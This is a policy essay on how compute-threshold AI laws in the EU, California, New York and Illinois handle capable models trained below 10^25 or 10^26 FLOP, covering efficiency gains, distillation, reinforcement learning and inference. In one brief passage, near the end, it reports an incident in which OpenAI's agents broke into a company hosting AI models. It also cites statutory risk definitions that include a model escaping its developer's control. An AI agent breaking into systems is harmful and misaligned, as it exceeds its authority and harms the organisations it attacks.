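# Regulating Risky AI Models That Fall Below Training Compute Thresholds

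## What compute thresholds do, and which rules still apply below them

A compute threshold is an amount of computation set in law. Only developers who use more than that amount to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model take on extra safety duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities or reporting accidents to a public authority. The European Union adopted a threshold in 2024 and California did so in 2025; New York and Illinois have since enacted their own. All four laws concern general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots and coding assistants, and are based on the observation that models trained with more computation can usually do more.

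Developers have trained some capable models with less computation than the thresholds, so the extra duties don't apply to them. Legislators, companies and researchers disagree about what to do with these models. Some would widen the threshold. Others would regulate large developers as companies, particular uses of AI, or the act of releasing a model. Others would rely on lawsuits after harm, or on protecting the laboratories and computer networks that an attacker would target, and some would add no rules at all. Much of the argument depends on what exactly each law counts and which ordinary laws cover a model below the threshold.

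### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. The same abbreviation often stands for operations per second, a measure of a chip's speed. A September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) confuses the two, giving the threshold in an earlier state bill as operations "per second". The laws count total operations, so a slow cluster that runs for a year and a fast one that runs for a month can reach the same figure.

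Anyone who knows two facts about a language model can estimate its total. The model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text cut into tokens, fragments that average a little less than an English word. For each token the computer first pushes the text through the model to get a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication, one addition). It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should shift to improve the prediction, which takes about four. Hence the rule of thumb:

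training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a little under two-thirds of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about a sixteenth of the 10^26 in the American state laws. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to figures Meta published in 2024. The same calculation gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nearly four times the EU threshold but well below California's. Because a model can be above one threshold and below the other, the phrase "sub-threshold model" means little unless it refers to a specific law.

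By the same formula, the developer would have to train the 70-billion-parameter model on about 24 trillion tokens to cross the EU threshold and about 238 trillion to cross California's.

The formula gives only a rough estimate. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction should be counted. The formula also fits poorly when a model is trained on its own attempts at tasks (reinforcement learning), because generating those attempts takes computation too. It excludes inference compute, the computation used to run the finished model.

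Legislators like compute as a measure largely because a developer can know it early. After vetoing a first safety bill in 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, convened an expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. It compared possible thresholds by how soon a developer can determine the value, how easy the value is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does very well on timing because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. Outside checking is harder, since outsiders have to guess the compute from a company's hardware if the company doesn't publish parameter or token counts. In the passages that the committee quotes, the Working Group calls any single metric inadequate and asks for mechanisms that can replace the metric as well as update the number.

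### The four laws

The first American compute threshold came in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. State legislation kept the 10^26 figure but not the separate threshold for biological models.

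The table lists the laws now in force or enacted. The state entries follow the archived copy of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the amended New York text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the final text of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Law | Compute line | Revenue test | Main duties above the line | Start |
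|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP (a presumption) | None | Notify the European Commission; evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model against theft | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP (a definition) | Over $500 million a year for the full duties | All frontier developers: a short transparency report; incident reports within 15 days. Large ones also: a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | 1 January 2026 |
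| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP (a definition) | As in California | As in California, with incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 FLOP (a definition) | As in California | As in California, with incident reports within 72 hours and a yearly independent audit of large developers | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

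Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin's alert *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Pozza, Scott and White recount that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December after negotiating changes, which passed the second chamber in March 2026. The changes brought the law closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists a $500 million revenue test, which replaced a test based on compute, and a cut in the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The New York State Senate's page for the current statute, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives an effective date of 1 January 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) singles out its independent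 audit requirement as going further than the other two states' laws. The Illinois statute phases in its duties over two years. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists a disclosure filing with the state and whistleblower protections for 2027, and the safety framework and audits for 2028.

The revenue test applies only to developers that have already crossed the compute threshold, and divides them into large and small. A corporation with $100 billion in revenue whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train has no obligations under any of the three state laws. A company with $400 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer, but its transparency report only has to include such things as a website, contact details, the release date, the languages and formats the model handles, and its intended uses and restrictions.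 The company must also report serious incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but it does not have to publish an assessment of that risk.

All three statutes define "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Because the definition covers only frontier models, the risk of the same disaster from a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would not count.

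All three state laws add the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to that of the original training run. A company that trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has therefore crossed the threshold. A second company that downloads the result and fine-tunes it with little compute has probably not become a frontier developer, because California's and New York's definitions of that term depend on how much compute the company itself has used.

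Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations so far, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The firm interprets the laws as covering any developer whose models people in the three states can use, wherever the developer is based.

### A presumption and a definition

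The EU and California give their compute thresholds different legal weight, which determines what officials can do when a model's training compute is a poor indicator of its risk.

EU law classes a model as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue at the same time that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the category. The Commission may also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP on other grounds, a power that bears directly on proposals to widen the threshold, and it may amend the figure without new legislation.

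California defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Training compute is the only test that separates frontier models from other foundation models, so neither a developer's proof that a model is harmless nor an official's proof that it is dangerous changes its classification. Only the Legislature can change the definition, although the state's Department of Technology must recommend any updates by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. New York and Illinois wrote the same figure into their statutes. New York's law has a section on rulemaking, but the figure is part of the statutory definition.

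With a fixed definition, developers can calculate whether the law applies to them, and the state doesn't need staff who can judge what a model can do. The EU's approach requires such staff, as well as a willingness to single out a particular company's product. However, a fixed definition cannot adjust when a model turns out to be more dangerous than its training compute suggested, and California's legislators knew this when they chose one.

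### How SB 53 was narrowed

SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models above 10^26 FLOP that cost more than $100 million to train, and created a state board with power to update that scope. One of his objections was that "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the models it targeted. The law he signed a year later does not cover smaller models than SB 1047 would have, and no board can extend it, even though that objection, taken alone, seems to support wider coverage. But the later law also requires much less of the developers it covers.

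A July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described an earlier version of SB 53 that would have covered more models. Once a company had trained at least one foundation model above 10^26 FLOP, it counted as a "large developer". Its published safety protocol then had to cover its foundation models generally, including small ones, and it had to produce a transparency report before deploying any new one. It could leave out models that posed no material catastrophic risk, but it had to describe publicly how it did so.

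Suppose a company trained one model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and another with 5 × 10^24. The July text would have required the company either to cover the smaller model in its protocol or to exclude it in a way readers could examine, but the enacted law requires neither.

In early September, legislators amended the bill to exclude foundation models below the compute threshold. They also raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits beginning in 2030. Illinois has since adopted an audit requirement that starts earlier. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says the amendments were meant to address opponents' concerns. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright, and three more wanted amendments. The AI company Anthropic supported it.

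The same amendments removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, and left the Department of Technology to make recommendations. That power would have been of limited use for catching small, dangerous models. The July text allowed the Attorney General to redefine "large developer" from 2027, but not to bring in poorly resourced developers, or those well behind the frontier, without new legislation. If such developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to send the Legislature a proposal promptly. California therefore lost a way to keep the definition current among leading companies, and a formal requirement to alert the Legislature to risks from other developers. Losing company-wide coverage mattered more for sub-threshold models, at least for those from the biggest laboratories.

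In the statute's opening findings, the Legislature still accepts that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary. It also says it waited because it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

### What binds a sub-threshold model anyway

The EU has a lower tier of duties for all general-purpose models, whether or not they present systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold for this tier at roughly 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. By the rule of thumb, a model with one billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would fall just below the threshold, at 9 × 10^22 FLOP. The 70-billion-parameter model above uses about 60 times the threshold.

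A provider in this tier, meaning a company that places such a model on the EU market, must do four things:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, with the results of its evaluations, and give this to the authorities on request
- give companies that build products on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
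- publish a summary of the content it used for training

Open-source models get a partial exemption. The first two duties do not apply if a developer releases a model under a free licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and publishes the parameters along with information on the model's architecture and use. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required. An open-weight model whose licence forbids commercial use does not qualify, so all four duties apply. The exemption also ends once a model enters the systemic-risk category. Unless the Commission designates it as a systemic-risk model, a fully open model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP is subject only to the copyright and training-summary duties, and these provisions do not require its developer to find out whether the model can help someone write malware.

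The American state laws have no lower tier. California's and Illinois's statutes come closest, since they encourage frontier developers to report serious incidents involving their smaller models but explicitly don't require it.

General law covers some of the risks from models below the thresholds, and the threshold statutes do not displace it. Section 30 of the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds the new duties to those under other law and preserves existing remedies. Criminal law applies to people whatever tools they use, so someone who breaks into a hospital's network commits the same offence whether they use a small model, a large one, or none. Sector regulators assess the product, so a company that sells diagnostic software may need a medical-device regulator's approval regardless of how much compute was used to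 train the model. The EU's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, also apply whatever model the system runs on, and people harmed by a model can sue in tort.

Consumer law comes closest to regulating what developers do before a model causes harm. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims by almost any business, so a developer that falsely advertises a small model as tested and safe risks legal action however much compute it used. But a ban on deception does not require testing, so a developer can release an untested model without breaking it, provided it makes no claims about testing or safety.

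## How capable models come to be trained below the thresholds

Compute thresholds use training compute to estimate what a model can do, but the relationship between compute and capability changes over time as developers get more capability from the same number of operations. Some of the computation behind a capable model also happens in another model's training run or after training ends, and the laws may not count it.

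Developers usually keep models small to save money, since smaller models are cheaper to run as well as to train. *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, a late 2024 article from Understanding AI, reports that Anthropic was then charging $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3.0 Opus, its largest model, and $15 for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Anthropic, the newer Sonnet beat the older Opus on a number of benchmarks. A company that can sell a better model at a fifth of the price has little reason to build a bigger one just for its size.

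### Better algorithms and data

The rule of thumb from the previous section (6 × parameters × training tokens) has no term for how much a model learns from each token. Developers improve this by filtering out duplicated and worthless text, so that the model learns as much from fewer tokens, and by changing the model's design. In a "mixture of experts", for instance, each token passes through only a small part of the model. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that its V3 model of December 2024 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and that it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek then built its reasoning model R1 on top of V3. In *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, van der Geest (2025) cites R1 as proof that a model can match much larger rivals with far less compute. The rivals' developers had not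 published their totals, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* compares OpenAI's GPT-4, which was released in March 2023 and reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters, with 8-billion-parameter models that matched it on key benchmarks 18 months later. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP that the research group Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. But matching GPT-4 on a few well-known tests does not mean matching it in general, because small models store fewer facts and developers tune their models for the popular tests.

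For a steadier estimate, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, compared models from 2012 to 2023 on how well they predicted text. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. A halving every eight months is roughly a 3-fold fall each year, and the interval runs from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. The time a capability takes to move from the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP down to the European one of 10^25 follows from the yearly rate:

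months for a 10-fold fall = 12 × log(10) ÷ log(yearly fall)

| Yearly fall in the compute a fixed capability needs | Months from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 47 |
| 3-fold | 25 |
| 6-fold | 15 |
| 16-fold | 10 |

The two faster rates lie outside Ho and colleagues' interval, but recent evidence from Anthropic is a reason to take them seriously. The nonprofit METR spent 11 weeks at the company examining how much AI was speeding up its research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported in November 2026 that scores on an internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, but this does not establish whether compute kept growing at its old pace.

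A rough conversion of this speed-up into efficiency gains assumes that compute had been growing 4-fold a year, near Epoch AI's long-run trend for leading models, and efficiency 3-fold, so that their product grew 12-fold. It also assumes that the index rises with the logarithm of that product. If the index then rises 1.3 times as fast while compute still grows 4-fold, efficiency must be improving about 6-fold a year. At 1.7 times as fast, it must be improving about 17-fold, and at METR's central figure of 1.9, about 28-fold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR as saying that a true speed-up of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. The conversion's assumptions add to this uncertainty, and it describes one company's best models, some of them unreleased. It supports little more than the claim that 3-fold may now be too slow.

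There is evidence, however, that training efficiency has improved much more slowly for small models than a single average rate implies. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) reran training experiments with older and newer methods and found that much of the historical gain came from the move to the transformer, the architecture that nearly all language models now use. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, so a rate measured at 10^26 FLOP may not hold at 10^23.

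Finding better training methods also takes compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work rather than the final training runs of released models. Laws that count the compute behind a particular model exclude separate experiments, so an efficient model can depend on a lot of compute that was never counted.

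### Why efficiency helps the leaders as well

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that greater compute efficiency has two simultaneous effects. The access effect lets more developers reach any given level of capability. The performance effect lets every developer get more from the compute it already has, so those with the most compute also advance as others catch up.

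If training becomes 10 times as efficient, a developer with 10^25 FLOP can build a model that used to take 10^26, and a developer with 10^26 can build one that would have taken 10^27. The second developer is still ahead and will probably discover new dangerous abilities first, which is a reason to keep watching the largest training runs most closely. But the first developer's model is now as capable as models trained with 10^26 FLOP were when legislators set the threshold at that level. A fixed threshold can therefore still identify the leading developers while missing a growing number of models that are as capable as those it was written to cover. How much this matters depends on whether danger comes from being at the frontier or from reaching a particular level of ability.

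Pilz and colleagues count cheaper chips as part of efficiency, but cheaper chips and better algorithms have opposite effects under a law that counts training operations. When operations get cheaper, more developers can afford to cross the threshold, so the law covers more of them. Only better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations needed for a given capability, which can bring it below the threshold.

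### Models built from other models

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). A strong teacher can write thousands of clean worked solutions, whereas ordinary web text is uneven and often wrong. It can also supply its probabilities for every possible next word, which show how good each alternative would have been. The student learns faster from this data, but the formula for its training compute leaves out the compute used to produce the teacher.

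Large developers use their own larger models to help train smaller ones. According to a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Understanding AI, Anthropic finished training a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and kept it in-house to generate training data for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help score its answers. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that distillation and related kinds of reuse reduce the compute needed by up to about 10-fold, so a capability that takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch might take 2 × 10^24 with a good teacher model. They base this estimate on experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes, and they ask for better measurements.

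Whether the teacher's compute belongs in the student's total is partly a legal question. California's statute counts the compute used for later changes to a model as well as for the original training run, but does not mention a teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos found the EU's AI Act also unclear when the teacher is itself below the threshold. Counting the teacher's compute raises other problems. If a company distils one large model into ten small ones, it is not obvious whether each should be assigned the teacher's whole total or a tenth of it. A developer that distils a competitor's model will also usually not know how much compute was used to train it.

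Developers can also enlarge a trained model, for example by adding layers, and continue training it. The larger model starts with what the smaller one had learned. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this takes 20% to 76% less compute than training from scratch. A model that would need 2 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch would then need between 4.8 × 10^24 and 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which could fall on either side of the EU threshold.

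### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers of language models first train a base model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then adapt it. Adaptation used to take little compute and have modest effects on general ability. In the three families of fine-tuned models that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, fine-tuning took less than 10% of the compute used for pretraining. They found a statistically significant gain of about 2% in general performance only once fine-tuning reached 14.4% of pretraining compute.

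Reinforcement learning has changed this. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programming tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, published figures that separate this stage from pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, lists his figures for four OpenAI models. Pretraining loss measures how badly the base model predicts text, so lower is better. The score comes from Anthropic's internal capability index.

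| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the best base model of the four but scores below both reasoning models. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also have nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

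Kaplan was arguing against a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to use pretraining loss as a shared speed limit for the industry, so he had a reason to choose striking cases. But OpenAI's own data support the same conclusion. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that the data show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its test text is a small sample. The pattern may also be ending, since the same data show pretraining improving sharply again from GPT-5.3 onwards.

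Total compute may have grown even if the loss stayed flat, because reinforcement learning also uses compute, and the American state laws count it. The amount counted depends on whether training includes generating the model's attempts as well as learning from them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from one takes about six. If a model writes ten attempts at a problem and the developer trains it on only the best, then each token of that attempt takes about 20 operations per parameter for generation and 6 for learning. A total that leaves out generation is less than a quarter of one that includes it. California's statute refers to compute for reinforcement learning without saying whether that includes generation, though the natural reading is that it does.

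A company can also apply reinforcement learning to a base model that someone else trained. According to thezvi in *AI #161 Part 1*, Composer 2, a coding model from the American company Cursor, appears to be the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.5 with reinforcement learning added. As the previous section explained, a small amount of further training probably does not make a company a frontier developer under California law.

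### Computation spent after training

A trained model can do better if whoever runs it uses more compute for each answer. The model can reason at length before replying, or produce many answers and have a checking program pick the best. It can also repeatedly use software tools, read the results and try again. The compute used in these ways is called inference compute, and it doesn't add to the training total.

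Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer than would normally be efficient usually makes up for about 100 times less training compute. In mathematics and programming, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more compute per answer makes up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute. Answers in these fields are often easy to check, so one correct answer among thousands of attempts is enough.

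The extra compute needed for each answer limits how far inference can substitute for training. A 70-billion-parameter model uses about 1.4 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens. If it uses 1,000 times as much to give a better answer, each answer takes 1.4 × 10^17 operations, and about 45 million answers take as much compute as the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP training run in the earlier example. A popular chatbot would reach that total quickly, but someone who needs a few hundred very good answers would stay far below it.

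Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined the EU's threshold, the revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them addresses inference. Ansari concludes that the claim "training compute determines capability" is now false at the frontier. This is correct if the claim means that nothing else matters, but training compute still matters, because a model trained with more of it generally gains more from the same amount of inference compute. Ansari also lists compression, which shrinks a finished model to fit on a personal computer. Compression changes who can run the model and where, but the compute used to train the original still counts toward the thresholds.

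The forum essay *METR Time Horizons* describes a dispute over how much of the recent progress came from inference. Ord holds that more inference has been the main driver, while others put more weight on reinforcement learning. The two are hard to separate because developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to make use of long reasoning. The difference matters considerably for a law based on training compute, because reinforcement learning adds to the total, at least in principle, whereas inference varies from user to user and no developer can know it when it classifies a model.

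### Specialised models

Most of a general-purpose model's training covers things that any one user will never ask about, and a model for a single field can leave them out. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its Evo 2 model on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, and the largest version has 40 billion parameters. The rule of thumb puts that version's training compute at 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under a quarter of the EU threshold but more than 20 times the revoked federal threshold of 10^23 for biological models.

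Such a model might fall outside the present laws even if it were trained with more compute. California's definition of a foundation model requires broad training data and general output, and the EU's category covers only models that can perform many different tasks. A model that only reads and writes genetic sequences may not meet either definition at any size. Far simpler systems also fall outside these laws, such as a risk-scoring program Van der Geest describes, which the Dutch tax agency used to look for benefit fraud. It needed very little computing power and wrongly flagged many low-income and minority families.

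### Several runs and several sites

Developers increasingly train a single model across several data centres, mostly because no one site has enough electricity. This does not reduce the number of operations, and it is harder to do well than training in one place because the machines must keep exchanging updates over long distances. The laws count all the operations used to train a model, wherever they take place, so splitting the training does not change the model's legal status. It does make the total harder for outsiders to check, because analysts often estimate a company's compute from the size of its largest cluster. Hyperdimensional considers training across thousands of locations conceivable if the method comes to work very well. The only case it calls unlikely is the most extreme one, in which millions of people lend their personal devices.

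When models share a pretraining run, each can stay below California's threshold even if the company's total compute for them exceeds it. Sharing a base model is common practice. A blogger's tests in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* suggest that every Claude model from Opus 4.7 onwards comes from the same pretraining run, because their knowledge of world events ends at about the same date, though this is speculation. Suppose that a shared run took 7 × 10^25 FLOP and that two products each added 2 × 10^25. Each product's total is 9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold, although the company used 1.1 × 10^26 on the pair.

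### Anthropic's disclosure

Until late 2026, models below the thresholds mostly came from smaller companies, were open-weight releases, or had the previous year's capabilities. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, he said these included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capability, and that certain models were well below that figure. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. Kaplan made the same claim the same day.

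McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and did not explain how Anthropic had counted. As the reinforcement-learning example shows, the counting method alone could determine which side of the threshold a model falls on. Nobody outside the company has verified the claim, and Kaplan is not an independent source because he is also a co-founder. METR saw Anthropic's training figures during its investigation, but its public findings describe how fast compute was growing and give no totals for particular models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended those cuts when the report came out, arguing in his post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap.

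Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and a reputation for getting more from less compute is worth money. But McCandlish used the disclosure to argue for a lower threshold, which he expects would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

Outside estimates neither confirm nor refute his claim. When Pistillo and Villalobos consulted Epoch AI's database at the end of 2024, it listed about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP and none known to be above 10^26. Epoch AI has since estimated that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. If that estimate and his claim are both right, xAI used at least five times as much compute on a single model as Anthropic used on most of its models a year later. But when companies publish nothing, Epoch AI relies on clues such as hardware, spending and test results, and an estimate based on test results will be too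 high for an unusually efficient developer. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, made a similar inference when it treated a larger training run as one likely reason for Claude Mythos Preview's jump in ability. That inference and his claim could both be correct, because he said only "most" models and a larger run need not have reached 10^26.

McCandlish also said that reliance on the 10^26 figure had left the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a company that hosts AI models, outside the scope of regulation. This claim is harder to accept as it stands, because IT之家 reports no compute figure for the models involved and McCandlish acknowledges that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data.

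If the main claim is true, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not frontier models under California's definition, even though some were among the most capable in the world. Anthropic remains a frontier developer as long as it has trained, or begun to train, at least one model above the threshold. When the company endorsed SB 53, it called the 10^26 threshold a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers.

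## Keeping the compute threshold but widening what it catches

Several proposals keep training compute as the test but try to catch more models. The simplest, which Anthropic favours, is a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Others would count more kinds of computation, set a lower threshold for a dangerous field such as biology, or let officials add models that the threshold misses. All of them depend on compute being worth keeping as a measure, which researchers have disputed since before most current laws existed.

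### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They concede that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but claim that it is better than the alternatives for one purpose, deciding which models deserve a closer look.

Regulators need an early, inexpensive way to decide which models the rules cover, and developers know their training compute before there is a model to test or any users to count. Because training compute roughly tracks what the developer spent, the regulatory duties fall mainly on companies that can afford them.

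Outsiders can also check compute, at least for large runs on rented hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that an NVIDIA A100, a common training chip of the early 2020s, performs at most 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would take about a year to reach 10^26 FLOP. In practice they would take longer, because chips never run at full speed throughout. A cloud company that rented out 10,000 chips for a year could confirm the total compute without seeing the model or its data.

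Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to game, because a developer who trains with less of it usually ends up with a weaker model. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because distillation and heavy use of inference both let a developer use less training compute and keep much of the capability.

They want the threshold to give regulators a view of the risks and make companies spend money on understanding them. Tests of the model should determine which safeguards it finally needs. A law may also attach precautions to the threshold, provided that developers can drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary. The AI policy newsletter Transformer defended the same two-stage design after Newsom's 2024 veto, in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*. It argued that a law without any threshold would require thousands of expensive evaluations of models that nobody expects to be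 dangerous, and that only the biggest companies could pay for them.

### The objection that compute predicts risk poorly

Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against thresholds in a 2024 essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Cohere based a primer for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), on her essay. The company disputes both steps in the reasoning behind thresholds: that more compute brings more capability, and that more capability brings more risk. Cleaner data, fine-tuning and better architectures raise capability without a matching rise in compute. Risk also depends on what data the developer used, how much safety work it did and where people deploy the model.

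For the first step, the primer notes that Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than Llama 3 8B, and that BLOOM 176B did worse than Cohere's own Aya 23 8B. These examples compare models by parameters, but the laws count operations. Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about five times the total for Llama 3 8B. That supports Cohere's point, though less strongly than a 22-fold difference in size would suggest. BLOOM's developers used only about 366 billion tokens and 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly half the total for Llama 3 8B. Some of these small models did better partly because they had more training. Cohere also has a commercial interest here, since it competes with companies that train much larger models.

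Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises real difficulties but misjudges what thresholds are for and misdescribes the laws that use them. An example in Cohere's primer supports them. The primer cites low birth weight as a threshold that works because its link to harm is clear and direct. But doctors also use that threshold, 2,500 grams, as a first filter. They watch babies below it more closely, and many of those babies are healthy.

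However, calling compute a first filter answers only the part of the objection that concerns harmless models above the threshold. Later tests can clear those models, though the developer loses some time and money, but dangerous models below the threshold never reach the tests. Heim and Koessler say that other kinds of regulation partly deal with these models, but the American state laws have no lower tier. A fix is therefore useful if it sends more of the dangerous models below the threshold to testing without sending all models there.

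### A lower number

A compute threshold meant to pick out the leading developers has to rise with the compute they use for training, which grows about 4-fold a year according to Heim and Koessler. A threshold meant to catch any model with a given ability has to fall as training becomes more efficient. The table starts from 10^26 FLOP on the day SB 53 took effect and assumes that training becomes 3 times more efficient each year, the central estimate from Ho and colleagues.

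| 1 January | Threshold that keeps pace with the largest runs | Threshold that keeps catching the same capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 |
| 2027 | 4 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2028 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 2029 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

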